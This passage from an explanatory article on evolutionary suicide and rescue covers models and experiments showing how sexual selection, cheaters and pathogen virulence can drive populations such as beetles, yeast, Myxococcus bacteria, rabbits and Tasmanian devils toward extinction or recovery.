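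Competition for mates can also protect a population. Most mutations weaken the animal that carries them, so males with many mutations tend to mate less. *Purging the Genome With Sexual Selection* argues that this can remove many harmful mutations from a population with little loss of fitness among females, although harm that males do to females may shrink or reverse the benefit.

Lumley and colleagues (2015), in *Sexual selection protects against extinction*, tested the idea on flour beetles. They kept populations for six to seven years under strong competition for mates (for example, 90 males to 10 females) or weak competition (for example, 10 males to 90 females). They then repeatedly mated brothers with sisters to expose hidden harmful mutations. After ten generations of inbreeding, every family line from the populations with weak or no sexual selection was extinct, while some lines from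 those with strong sexual selection were still alive after twenty.

In *Mating patterns influence vulnerability to the extinction vortex* (2020), a newer test with the same species, Godwin and colleagues compared populations in which each female had mated with one male and populations in which each had mated with several, after 95 generations of each pattern. They then exposed both groups to 15 generations of poor food, heat and sudden drops in numbers. All the single-male populations died out, while 60% of the others survived.

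Other species show a similar but weaker tendency. *Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness* (Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, 2019) combined 459 results from 65 evolution experiments. On average, sexual selection on males improved fitness, especially for females and under stressful conditions. The effect was smaller on direct measures of a population's success, including its extinction rate, than on traits less closely related to that success.

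The beetle and ostracod results don't necessarily conflict. The experiments measure how stronger competition affects a population's genes over about a hundred generations at most, whereas the fossils show the fate of species whose males had already evolved to devote a lot of resources to mating. A population could first benefit from losing harmful mutations and later suffer because its males devote so much to mating. No study has followed one population through both stages. None of these studies observed a runaway, so they are evidence about sexual selection in general more than about Fisher's process.

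The routes to extinction are clearest in models. Muir and Howard (1999) described one they called the Trojan gene effect, in *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success*. They considered an engineered gene that makes male fish larger, which wins them more matings, but makes the young of both sexes less likely to survive. Using data from the Japanese medaka, they calculated that 60 such fish released among 60,000 wild ones could drive the population extinct in about 40 generations. Because the gene kills daughters as well as sons, surviving males cannot make up the loss as they do in Lande's model. But this calculation is for one engineered gene with a large effect, and is little evidence of how often natural mutations raise mating success while lowering survival.

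Males can also injure females directly. Male common lizards, for example, bite females during mating. *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards* (Le Galliard and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on populations set up with too many males or too many females. More females died where males were in excess, which increased the excess. *Sexual conflict and the tragedy of the commons* (Rankin, Dieckmann and Kokko, 2011) reports that the lizard study predicted extinction within 40 years for populations starting with too many males. Because the researchers created the imbalance themselves, the experiment shows how a collapse could proceed once males are in excess, but not that selection would produce the excess.

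In Rankin, Dieckmann and Kokko's model, males' harassment of females can evolve. A male that harasses more gets more matings but raises the risk of death for both himself and the females. The added risk to each female rises with the number of males per female. If 100 males share 100 females and 20 of the females die, each survivor faces 25% more harassment, so still more of them die. When males and females are born in equal numbers, the population goes extinct if each increase in harassment brings a larger gain in matings than the last and if harassment harms females more than males.

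The researchers checked this with simulations of individual animals. When harassment did males little harm and females could not evolve resistance, all 25 simulated populations died out. When it harmed males more than females, 23 of 25 persisted. When it did males little harm but females could evolve resistance, the resulting arms race between the sexes kept all 25 populations alive, at almost twice the average size.

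The level of harassment did not determine which populations survived. In one of the model's examples, harassment evolved to a high level but the population survived, because harassment killed more males than females and left few males per female. In another, harassment stayed relatively low but the population died out, because the victims were mostly female. Runaway selection may greatly exaggerate a trait while endangering only its bearers, and a modest increase may wipe out a population if each loss of females makes further losses more likely.

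## How adaptation can push a population over a threshold to extinction

The extinctions in the harassment model are examples of evolutionary suicide, in which a viable population dies out because of its own adaptation.

Evolutionary suicide is the extinction of a population that would have survived if its traits had stopped changing. Its surroundings may stay constant. Most explanations of extinction instead assume that the population adapts too slowly when the climate shifts or a new enemy arrives.

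Evolutionary suicide in the strict sense requires a threshold trait value beyond which the population has no viable equilibrium. A population that only becomes rare, as the consumers did in the earlier model, does not meet this definition, even if chance then kills the last few individuals.

### Prey that become too timid

*Evolutionary suicide of prey*, by Vitale and Kisdi, re-examined the earliest known example, a model that Matsuda and Abrams published in 1994. Prey that spend more time foraging have more young but expose themselves to more predators. The number of predators is fixed because they live on other food. Predators stop hunting while they eat and digest a catch, so when prey are plentiful and active, most predators are busy and each prey animal is fairly safe. Most predators are searching when prey are scarce or hide.

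Suppose foraging is dangerous enough that a slightly more timid mutant does better than other prey. As timid prey spread, predators catch less, and more of them are searching at any moment. Each hour of foraging becomes more dangerous, so selection favors timidity even more. Timid prey also have fewer young, so the prey population shrinks, which again leaves more predators searching.

With the numbers from one of Matsuda and Abrams's examples, the growth rate per head is

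*c*/(1 + *c*) − 0.1 − 0.25*N* − 0.45*c*/(1 + *cN*)

Here *c* is the foraging effort and *N* the density of prey. The first term is births, the last is deaths from predation, and the middle two are other deaths, which rise with crowding. The share of predators that are searching is 1/(1 + *cN*). Solving for the stable population gives these results, where the last two columns show what an individual would gain and lose, per unit of effort, by foraging slightly more:

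| Foraging effort | Prey density | Predators searching | Added births | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 11% | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 16% | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 29% | 0.111 | 0.131 |
| 1.6 | 0.78 | 44% | 0.148 | 0.200 |

In every row, extra foraging adds more deaths than births, so selection favours less of it.

The equation also has a critical density, below which the prey die out because there are too few of them to keep the predators busy. This density rises from 0.55 to 0.65 as effort falls from 4 to 1.6. At an effort of about 1.58, the falling stable density meets the critical density at 0.71 and both disappear, which mathematicians call a fold. When mutants with slightly lower effort take over, deaths exceed births at every density and the population crashes.

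Much more timid prey, with an effort between one third and two thirds, could survive in this example. But small mutations cannot take the population across the gap to that range, so it goes extinct first.

The result depends on what else the predators eat. If they eat only the evolving prey, they starve as it becomes scarce, so the danger to the prey falls and there is no fold. Most real predators depend only partly on any one prey species, so Vitale and Kisdi added a second prey species and varied how much the predators gain from eating the evolving one. With one set of parameter values, the original collapse occurred only if the predators gained very little. With slightly larger gains, the prey died out through growing oscillations, and with still larger gains it could not survive at any foraging effort. With another set, the prey evolved to extinction over a wide range of gains.

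Both cases assume that a predator hunts one species at a time, for example because the two live in different habitats. If predators hunt both together, the time they spend on the common species protects the rare one, and the fold disappears.

Vitale and Kisdi also found an indirect route to extinction. If predators gain a lot from eating the evolving prey, it can support so many predators that the other prey species dies out. The predators then have nothing else to eat, so the evolving prey seems safe if only these two species are considered. But as it becomes more timid, predator numbers fall until the other prey species can return. That species then feeds the predators, and the evolving prey keeps evolving until it goes extinct.

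### Why the fall is usually sudden

The timid prey decline gradually to a density of 0.71 and then drop suddenly to zero. In *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2000) proved that such a drop is necessary for evolutionary suicide in a model of many local populations linked by dispersal. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) worked out the full conditions for evolutionary suicide and showed that it can also occur in a single population.

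The reasoning is easiest to follow in a population without a sudden drop in size. Let growth per head be *r*(*x*) − *N*, where *N* is population density and *r*(*x*) is the growth rate of a type with trait *x* in an empty environment. The population settles at *N* = *r*(*x*), so it would shrink smoothly to nothing as *r* approached the extinction boundary at zero. If the residents have an *r* of 0.05, their density is also 0.05. A mutant beyond the boundary, with an *r* of −0.05, has a growth rate of −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10 and dies out, as it would even in an empty environment. A mutant with an *r* of 0.10 has a growth rate of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and takes over. Selection therefore moves the population away from the boundary.

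The same holds for smooth boundaries in general. Near such a boundary, there are so few residents that a mutant's environment is almost empty. A type from beyond the boundary cannot grow in an empty environment, and the few residents change the environment too little to help it. At a sudden drop, however, the residents are still numerous, so a mutant can thrive in the environment they maintain even if its own descendants could not maintain it.

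An invented example shows how. Each member of a population contributes an amount *c* to a shared good, as the bacteria in the chemostat did with their enzyme. Growth per head is

4*cN*/(1 + *cN*) − *N* − 1

minus a tiny cost of contributing, say 0.001*c*. Births rise with the total contribution *cN* and level off at 4, and deaths rise with crowding. A mutant that contributes *c*′ has the same share of the good and the same crowding as everyone else, so its invasion fitness is just the cost it saves, 0.001(*c* − *c*′). Less generous mutants always invade. Leaving out the tiny cost, the population changes like this:

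| Contribution | Stable population | Critical density |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Below 1 | None | None |

The population shrinks by only 14% when the contribution falls by half, from 4 to 2, but it shrinks by 40% when the contribution falls by a sixth, from 1.2 to 1, and the next decrease drives the population extinct.

Suppose a mutant that contributes 0.95 appears among residents that contribute 1. The residents' total contribution is 1, which gives every individual a birth rate of 2 and a death rate of 2. The mutant has the same rates apart from a small advantage from contributing less, so it spreads. Once it has replaced the residents, the total contribution is 0.95 and the birth rate is 1.95, while the death rate is still 2. The population declines, which shrinks the shared good further. At half the original density,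 the birth rate is 1.29, still below the death rate of 1.5.

In this example, a mutant's success depends on both how many residents there are and how much they contribute. With *r*(*x*) − *N*, it depends only on their number. Gyllenberg and Parvinen identified the dependence on contributions as essential for evolutionary suicide, and proved that suicide cannot occur in a standard family of age-structured models that lacks it.

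A drop alone does not guarantee evolutionary suicide, because selection must also move the population toward the drop. In another of Vitale and Kisdi's examples, the prey evolve away from the fold. If the population has another stable state, it may end up there instead of going extinct.

The critical density in both examples comes from an Allee effect, meaning that individuals do worse when there are too few others. In the model of linked populations, the evolving trait is how readily individuals leave their patch. Travellers may die on the way, and catastrophes occasionally empty a patch. Gyllenberg and colleagues found that dispersal could evolve until the whole network died out if local populations had an Allee effect, or if the risk of catastrophe depended on local numbers in certain ways. Parvinen (2007), in *Evolutionary suicide in a discrete-time metapopulation model*, found that the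 same could happen in a related model, but not after the population had branched into two types.

### Collapse through widening swings

In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) found that a population whose numbers fluctuate can drive itself extinct even when selection maximises a fixed quantity. Under such selection, the type that takes over is the one that copes best with a poor environment, and Gyllenberg and Parvinen had already shown that a stable and an unstable equilibrium cannot meet and vanish.

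One of their models is like the earlier consumer model, except that the resource has an Allee effect. Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, but it cannot recover if it falls below 0.125. Consumers that harvest more intensively always invade. As they do, the steady state is replaced by a cycle in which consumers multiply, deplete the resource and starve, and the resource then regrows.

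More intensive harvesting makes the swings wider, and the system collapses at an intensity of about 0.224. At that intensity, the consumers could break even at a resource density of 0.5, four times the critical density, but the system never settles there. The swings carry the resource to a density from which it cannot recover, and both the resource and the consumers die out. When the model also had consumers harm one another directly, selection no longer maximised anything, and the system collapsed through a fold bifurcation.

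Their other model has no frequency dependence. The population in the next generation is *sN*²e<sup>−*N*</sup>, where *N* is the present population and *s* is the evolving growth rate. A type with an *s* 5% higher leaves 5% more offspring whatever its rivals do, so selection always raises *s*. As *s* rises, the population begins to fluctuate and then becomes chaotic. The population dies out if it falls below a critical density, which is 0.056 at a growth rate of 19. At that rate, a population of 2 rises to 10.3 in the next generation, overcrowding cuts it to 0.069 in the one after, and it recovers. At a growth rate of 20, the critical density is 0.053. A population of 2 rises to 10.8 and then falls to 0.047, so it dies out. Parvinen and Dieckmann put the threshold growth rate for extinction at about 19.63.

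A mutant here does not need to exploit its neighbours to gain its advantage, so evolutionary suicide does not require a tragedy of the commons, though most published examples involve one. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* describes a similar collapse in a model of how individuals choose sites. Evolution usually reduces population fluctuations in that model, but with a strong Allee effect it can drive the population to a point from which it cannot recover.

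Before a fold, numbers typically decline steadily, which someone monitoring the population might notice. There may be no such decline before a collapse caused by population swings, and the only warning may be a change in the size or timing of the swings.

### Pathogens that shrink their hosts smoothly to zero

The argument about smooth boundaries requires calculating how a mutant would grow in an empty environment. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, pointed out that some disease models don't allow this calculation. If hosts infect one another through chance encounters, a pathogen spreads more slowly as hosts become rarer. But animals seek out mates even when mates are rare, and a shrinking herd occupies less ground, so each host may still meet as many others as before. The pathogen's spread then depends on the share of hosts that are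 healthy, regardless of how many hosts there are. With no hosts, that share is zero divided by zero, so the mutant's growth can't be calculated.

In such models, a shortage of hosts does not in itself favour milder strains. The pathogen can evolve until the host population declines smoothly to zero, and the pathogen dies out with it. In one example, virulence (the extra death rate that infection causes) rises as the pathogen evolves, and the hosts die out when virulence passes 1.18.

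Virulence can also drive a host population extinct by evolving downward. Hosts with milder infections live longer and so have more time to infect others, which leaves more of the population infected. If infected hosts have few young, the population may no longer replace itself. In another example, strains that start out highly virulent become milder until virulence falls below 6, where the hosts die out. Strains that start out mild settle near 1, and the hosts survive. Boldin and Kisdi consider this decline in virulence especially worrying when a pathogen jumps to a new species, because it may start out far too virulent for its new host.

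A change unrelated to the disease can turn a safe end state into a fatal one. In a third example, mild strains evolve to a virulence of 0.84 and stay there. When Boldin and Kisdi raised the hosts' death rate from other causes, mild strains instead evolved past 0.845, the new extinction threshold.

This exception to the theorem requires contact rates to stay constant down to the last few hosts. If contacts become rarer as host numbers approach zero and there is no Allee effect, some hosts always survive in the equations. The pathogen could still reduce them to so few that they die out by chance.

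Two theoretical papers extend the idea. *A mathematical framework of consumer-resource dynamics* (2025) models a virus and its host, and the outcome depends on which of them evolves in larger steps. If it is the virus, it soon makes its host too unfit to survive and then dies out itself, whereas if it is the host, only the virus disappears. Gárriz and Mirrahimi (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi approach for the evolutionary dynamics of a model*, studied populations whose members pass genes directly to one another, as bacteria can. A gene passed this way can spread even if it makes its carriers reproduce less. Gárriz and Mirrahimi proved that under some conditions the population settles where selection balances the transfer of genes, and that under others it gradually evolves a trait so harmful that the population dies out.

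### Evolutionary rescue

Adaptation can also save a population that would otherwise die out, a process biologists call evolutionary rescue. It happens when the environment has become so harsh that individuals no longer replace themselves, but this favours any type that can. According to Svensson and Connallon, survival depends on a race between adaptation and environmental change.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000, each individual leaves 0.95 offspring on average. About 190,000 more will be born before the population disappears. If one birth in a million produces a mutant that could save it, the chance that such a mutant appears in time is about 17%. If each individual leaves 0.99 offspring, there will be about 990,000 more births, and the chance is 63%. The decline itself makes rescue harder, because a smaller population produces fewer mutants. *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary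 rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* notes that doctors treating bacterial infections and cancers want to prevent rescue.

Evolutionary rescue and evolutionary suicide can result from the same process. *Evolutionary rescue*, a review of the theory, cites Ferrière and Legendre (2013) for the point that a population partly creates the environment it adapts to. Evolution can therefore improve or worsen that environment even while outside conditions are changing. *Multi‐scale effects of habitat loss and the role of trait evolution* found both effects in one model. When consumers could evolve, they overexploited their food and became rarer, but they also survived a greater loss of habitat than consumers that could not evolve. Adaptation can therefore shrink a population without bringing it closer to extinction.

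*Indirect evolutionary rescue* describes predators that avoid extinction because their prey adapts. This is the counterpart of Vitale and Kisdi's indirect suicide.

Models of evolutionary suicide may rule out rescue by assumption. Most of them use adaptive dynamics, which assumes that a population reaches equilibrium before the next mutant appears. A population that has crossed a threshold therefore dies out before a better-adapted mutant can arise. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* lets population size and traits change together, and finds that a population with an Allee effect can sometimes recover from a decline that would otherwise have been fatal. This requires selection during the decline to favour traits that help the population recover. That wouldn't happen in the shared-good example, because selection favours individuals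 that contribute less, whatever the population density.

### Whole communities and misleading crashes

A species can also die out because its neighbours evolve. *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics* (Nguyen and Vural, 2021) derives formulas for when this happens in communities where many species adapt to one another. A species can decline smoothly to zero in this case, because the theorem about sudden drops covers only a species' own evolution. The formulas imply that larger communities lose species faster, since the first extinction comes sooner when more species could die out.

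Species in danger of extinction are often hard to identify. In simulations with 100 species, a forecast based on each species' present numbers and initial rate of decline picked the first to die out only 54% of the time. A forecast that included effects passed on through other species was right 93% of the time. The simulations used made-up interactions between species, and the method applies only to well-mixed, asexual species with rare mutations. The percentages therefore measure how well the forecasts match the simulations, and nobody has shown that the forecasts would be as accurate for a real ecosystem.

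Gradual evolution can also end in what looks like a catastrophe. Bertram, Gomez and Masel (2016), in *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics*, modelled a population in an environment that worsens in small steps, each of which slightly raises the death rate. Falling about 50 steps behind in adapting would be fatal. If steps come more often than once every 150 generations, the population cannot keep up and dies out within thousands of generations. If they come about once every 180 generations, it typically stays around 20 steps short of perfect adaptation and can last far longer.

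The population still dies out eventually. Several steps may come in quick succession, or useful mutations may be slow to appear. The population then shrinks, so it produces fewer useful mutations and falls further behind. An observer would see a long period of stability and then a crash, although no unusually large disturbance had occurred.

The extinctions in this model are failures to adapt, so they are not evolutionary suicide. But both processes can turn gradual changes into a sudden collapse, and a catastrophe can also cause a sudden collapse. The speed of a collapse in the fossil record is therefore poor evidence of its cause. The model also produces a constant risk of extinction in established populations, similar to the pattern Van Valen reported, without requiring species to harm one another.

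Evolution can also raise a population's risk of extinction without pushing it over a threshold. In *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026), the strategies that produce the fastest growth are not the ones with the lowest extinction risk. Large populations evolve toward the fastest growth, and only small ones evolve toward the safer strategies.

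### What the models prove

These models prove that selection can drive a viable population to extinction, even in a constant environment and even when it maximises a fixed quantity. They also show that this usually requires a critical density, or something else that makes population size drop suddenly, and selection that continues toward that drop. According to Vitale and Kisdi, small changes to a model that produces evolutionary suicide do not prevent that outcome, but their first set of parameter values shows that larger changes may.

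The number of such models does not show how often populations destroy themselves, because theorists look for conditions that produce the effect. Vitale and Kisdi give a method for building such models, in which they choose the foraging effort at which the prey should die out, then work out what relation between foraging and births would cause it. They admit that this relation is the least justified part of the model.

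Parvinen and Dieckmann leave open the possibility that evolutionary suicide is fairly common. Many species have died out, and it is difficult to tell whether their own adaptation was the cause. Parvinen and Dieckmann also list many things that can prevent evolutionary suicide, such as added disadvantages of the evolving trait, simultaneous evolution of another trait, and populations spread over many places. Svensson and Connallon call the published scenarios hypothetical.

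Whether adaptation causes extinction depends largely on where selection would stop if the population survived long enough. Suppose that contributing to the shared good also brings the contributor a small private benefit, so that the best contribution for an individual is 1.5. Selection then stops at 1.5, with a stable population of 2. If the best contribution for an individual is 0.9, selection pushes contributions below the threshold of 1, and the population dies out. The benefit to the individual and the needs of the population have separate causes, so we cannot tell from theory alone which case is more common. Biologists would have to measure both the threshold and the strength of selection near it in real populations.

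## Cases of self-inflicted collapse in the laboratory and the wild

Microbiologists can look for such thresholds by starting many populations at different sizes and with different mixtures of types, then seeing which ones die out. With the right comparisons, they can also tell what caused a collapse. Selection caused it if a harmful type became more common and the population would have survived without that type. But a population can also die without any change in its inherited traits, or because of something the researchers did. In the chemostat experiment with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Lynn and colleagues added the non-producers, but selection then favoured those cells, and populations without them survived.

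### Cheaters in a bacterium that forms spores

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperates when it starves. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, and a small minority become spores, as *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes. The rest die or remain rod-shaped cells.

The cells coordinate by exchanging chemical signals, and some mutants cannot make one of the required signals. On their own, these mutants form few spores or none. Among normal cells, they respond to their neighbours' signals and form more than their share of spores, so microbiologists call them cheaters.

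A cheater can spread quickly. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports a test in which one cheater made up 1% of the cells before starvation and about 25% of the spores afterwards, a 33-fold rise in the ratio of cheaters to normal cells. If the advantage stayed that large, another round of starvation would raise the cheaters' share to 92%.

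By then there would be too few normal cells to supply the signal. *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* reports what happened when normal cells were mixed at different ratios with mutants lacking a working copy of the signalling gene *csgA*. When normal cells outnumbered the mutants by two or four to one, the mutants cheated throughout development. At equal numbers, they gained an advantage only in the last stage, when spores form. With two mutants for every normal cell, a few mounds appeared but neither type formed many spores, and with four, development failed completely.

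Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, followed mixed populations of cheaters and normal cells through repeated starvation. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a summary of the experiment, each of three genetically distinct cheaters began as 1% of a population of normal cells. Each population went through five cycles, and each cycle consisted of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar.

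Some cheaters persisted at high frequency and hardly affected the total population, while others persisted only after a crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal cells survived, and in others everything died. Populations are at risk when they starve, because cheaters can grow in broth without help but cannot form enough spores by themselves to start the next cycle. A crash can eliminate only the cheaters because, once signals are scarce, normal cells may still form a few spores while the cheaters form none.

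One population escaped in a different way, through evolutionary rescue from a collapse that selection had helped to cause. A cheater acquired a mutation that restored its ability to cooperate, and the new strain, which the researchers named Phoenix, replaced the original cooperator. Phoenix's cheating parent could not exploit it. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports that a single mutation was responsible and that most of the mixed populations in these experiments died out.

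The extinctions are good evidence that selection can destroy a population, since the cheaters were rare at the start. But the researchers chose the strains and kept them well mixed. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, Schaal, Yu and colleagues tested a *csgA* mutant against strains from nature, and it failed to cheat on any of them. A cheater that can ruin the strain it came from may therefore be harmless to its species as a whole.

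Natural strains can destroy one another even when none of them is a cheater. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, paired nine strains from distant places in every possible combination. All nine formed spores well on their own, but most pairs were hostile, and some mixed populations went extinct. These outcomes resulted largely from the researchers' decision to mix strains that had not lived together.

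Cheaters also gained little or nothing if they or the normal cells had grown on scarce food before the famine. A sharp fall in numbers (a bottleneck) may also separate cheaters from the cells they exploit. If a tenth of a large population are cheaters and five random cells start a new population, there is a 59% chance that none is a cheater. AZoLifeSciences' *Cooperation's Fate* (2026) describes an experiment at the Indian Institute of Science in which repeated bottlenecks changed how cooperation evolved in *M. xanthus*.

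### Yeast that share an enzyme

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose if some of its cells make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into the simpler sugars glucose and fructose. The splitting happens just outside the cell membrane, so the cell that made the enzyme keeps about 1% of these sugars and the rest drifts away to other cells.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew producers together with a strain that lacks the invertase gene. Every day they diluted each culture 667-fold into fresh medium. A population of producers alone died out if it started too small, because sparse cells could not release enough sugar to grow fast.

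In the mixed cultures, the population's size and make-up affected each other. When producers were plentiful, there was enough sugar for all, and non-producers grew faster because they did not have to make the enzyme. As producers became scarcer, less sugar was available and the whole population shrank. The 1% of the sugar that producers keep for themselves then let them grow faster than non-producers, and the sugar supply recovered. Sanchez and Gore tracked 60 cultures for five days and found that those above a boundary spiralled toward a stable mixture. Those below it died out even though producers were becoming more common, because the recovery came too late.

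When non-producers invade a healthy population, it ends up at the stable mixture:

| | Producers only | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per microlitre | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Share of producers | 100% | 8.6% |
| Producers per microlitre | 59,600 | about 5,000 |
| Producers after the usual 667-fold dilution | 89 | 7 |
| Producers after a 32,000-fold dilution | 1.9 | 0.16 |

The invasion reduced the total population by only 3% but the number of producers by 92%. When Sanchez and Gore diluted six producer-only populations and six mixed populations 32,000-fold for one day, all the producer-only populations recovered and all the mixed ones died. Across a range of such shocks, the largest that a mixed population could survive was about a fifth as strong as the largest that producers alone could survive.

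The speed of change also mattered. When the daily dilution rose suddenly from 667-fold to 1,739-fold and stayed there, only one of six mixtures survived. All six survived when they spent ten days at 1,333-fold in between. Selection made the mixtures more fragile than the producer populations, which survived both treatments, but they collapsed only after an outside disturbance.

Non-producers can also benefit a yeast population. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that about a tenth of yeast strains do not secrete invertase, and that in one set of experiments a mixture of producers and non-producers produced more yeast than producers alone.

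The yeast in Sanchez and Gore's experiment survived invasion because producers keep a little of the sugar they release. In *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*, Waite and Shou engineered yeast that lacked this and any other known protection against cheaters. Theory predicted that cheaters would destroy every culture. Some cultures did die out, but in others cooperators soon took over, even though they were initially less fit than the cheaters.

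Both types were also adapting to a shortage of nutrients. If a cooperator by chance acquired a useful enough mutation before the cheaters did, the mutation's benefit outweighed the disadvantage of cooperating. The theorem about collapse in the chemostat excludes this possibility by assuming that both types grow equally well on the same food. If producers can maintain their numbers on less food than non-producers need, they may survive and eliminate the non-producers.

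### Bacteria that acidify their surroundings

A population can destroy itself without evolving. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium containing 1% glucose. As the cells consumed the glucose, they released acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4. The bacteria cannot survive at that acidity, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

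To check that the acid was responsible, the researchers added more buffer, a substance that resists changes in pH. A small addition delayed the deaths, and a large one prevented them. At an intermediate level, populations that started dense died within a day, while those that started sparse grew and survived. This is the reverse of an Allee effect, in which sparse populations do worse. When the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium every day, populations with the intermediate amount of buffer rose and fell sharply, because a dense population one day left few survivors for the next.

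Slowing growth could save the bacteria. Populations with little glucose survived because they produced little acid, whereas those with more than about 0.2% glucose could poison themselves. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt also rescued populations, but high doses killed them.

Ratzke and colleagues describe a microbial population that dies within a day of reaching rich food because its cells acidify their surroundings. They call this ecological suicide. It differs from evolutionary suicide because no new type has to spread, since every cell already produces the acid.

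Evolution may still explain why the bacteria have such a dangerous metabolism. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that a cell that consumes glucose quickly gains an advantage over slower neighbours, while all of them suffer from the acid. If so, the collapse would be the final result of earlier selection. They did not run the competition between fast and slow strains needed to test this. Some *Burkholderia* bacteria have evolved to detect crowding and change their metabolism before the medium becomes deadly, and mutants that cannot detect crowding kill themselves.

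The figure of about a quarter of soil microbes, quoted earlier from TheScienceBreaker, comes from this study, which started with 119 strains from soil but tested only the ones that changed the pH most. Of the 21 in the final results, five died with little buffer and grew with more. Four others grew more slowly with little buffer, 11 were hardly affected, and one grew better. The five that died are 24% of this selected group but only 4% of the original collection, though some of the untested strains might have died too.

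Nobody knows how often this happens in soil. The number of bacteria in the cultures was realistic, and soil resists changes in pH slightly less than the medium did. But the cultures were closed and constantly shaken, so no cell could escape the acid.

Selection can apparently make such instability worse. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, describe an experiment by Michael Travisano and colleagues in which bacterial populations crashed more often as they adapted to a stressful environment. The dangerous change arose during the experiment, without the researchers adding a harmful strain.

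### How much harm selection favours in a pathogen

A pathogen depends on its hosts much as a cheater depends on cooperators, but killing them quickly can reduce its own spread. Suppose that an infected animal would infect 9*v*/(1 + *v*) others a year if all the animals it met were susceptible, where *v* is the pathogen's virulence. More virulent strains produce more infectious particles, but with diminishing returns. An infection lasts 1/(0.25 + *v*) years on average, where 0.25 is the combined rate of recovery and death from other causes. In this invented example, three strains compare as follows:

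| Virulence | New infections per year | Length of infection (years) | New infections per case | Susceptible share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.44 | 2.7 | 38% |

The last column gives the share of animals that must be susceptible for each case to cause one new case. The middle strain can hold steady when only 25% are susceptible. Neither of the others can spread at that level, so the middle strain eliminates both. It does so by leaving the fewest susceptible hosts, in line with the pessimisation principle of Metz and colleagues.

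Roy Anderson and Robert May developed this trade-off in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* (1982). It contradicts the old idea that pathogens always become mild, but it doesn't guarantee that hosts will survive, because the most successful level of virulence depends on transmission and may be more than the host population can bear. The trade-off also fails to limit virulence if the pathogen has another way to persist. A pathogen that lives harmlessly in one species loses little by wiping out another. If several strains share one host, the strain that multiplies fastest inside it may outcompete the others even if it shortens the infection for all of them.

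### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known test of this theory began in 1950, when Australian authorities released myxoma virus to kill European rabbits. The virus causes a mild disease in its original South American host, but the first strain released killed more than 99% of the laboratory rabbits infected with it, usually within two weeks. An observer at the time could reasonably have expected the virus to eradicate the rabbits or die out with them.

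After the myxoma virus was released among Australia's wild rabbits in 1950, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected samples of it from wild rabbits, tested them on laboratory rabbits and sorted them into five grades of virulence. Within a few years, the most lethal grade had become uncommon, and strains of intermediate grade, which killed roughly 70 to 95% of laboratory rabbits, were the most common.

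The way mosquitoes spread the virus explains much of this. They pick it up on their mouthparts when they bite through infected skin. The original strain killed a rabbit so fast that mosquitoes had only a few days to pick up the virus. The mildest strains left little virus in the skin, and the rabbits recovered. Rabbits with an intermediate strain stayed infectious for longer.

The rabbits evolved too. Fenner's group regularly tested young wild rabbits from one area with the same strain of virus. It killed about 90% of them at first and only about a quarter after seven epidemics.

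Greater resistance in turn favoured more aggressive viruses, since mild strains could hardly spread among resistant rabbits. Peter Kerr and colleagues (2017) infected laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance, with viruses collected in the 1990s. Many of the rabbits died rapidly with severely weakened immune systems, so virulence had not declined steadily. People caused the initial crash by introducing the virus, and the rabbits and the virus then evolved in ways that helped both persist.

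### The tumour disease of Tasmanian devils

Researchers made a more explicit forecast of extinction for the Tasmanian devil, a carnivorous marsupial. In 1996, a photographer recorded devils with large tumours on their faces. The tumours are a contagious cancer that nearly always kills. Devils spread it by biting each other, which passes living cancer cells from one animal to another.

These cells are a product of selection. They descend from a single devil, and their lineage has outlived that animal by spreading to others. The lineage has no other host, so if the devils die out, it will survive only in laboratories.

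*Transmission dynamics of Tasmanian devil facial tumor disease may lead to disease-induced extinction* (Hamish McCallum and colleagues, 2009) reports on six sites. At one, the population had fallen by up to 90% in 12 years, but more than half of the two- and three-year-olds were still infected. Devils bite one another during the mating season, and they seek out mates even when few are left. Boldin and Kisdi found that a pathogen can drive its host population smoothly to zero under these conditions, and McCallum and colleagues warned that extinction was a serious possibility.

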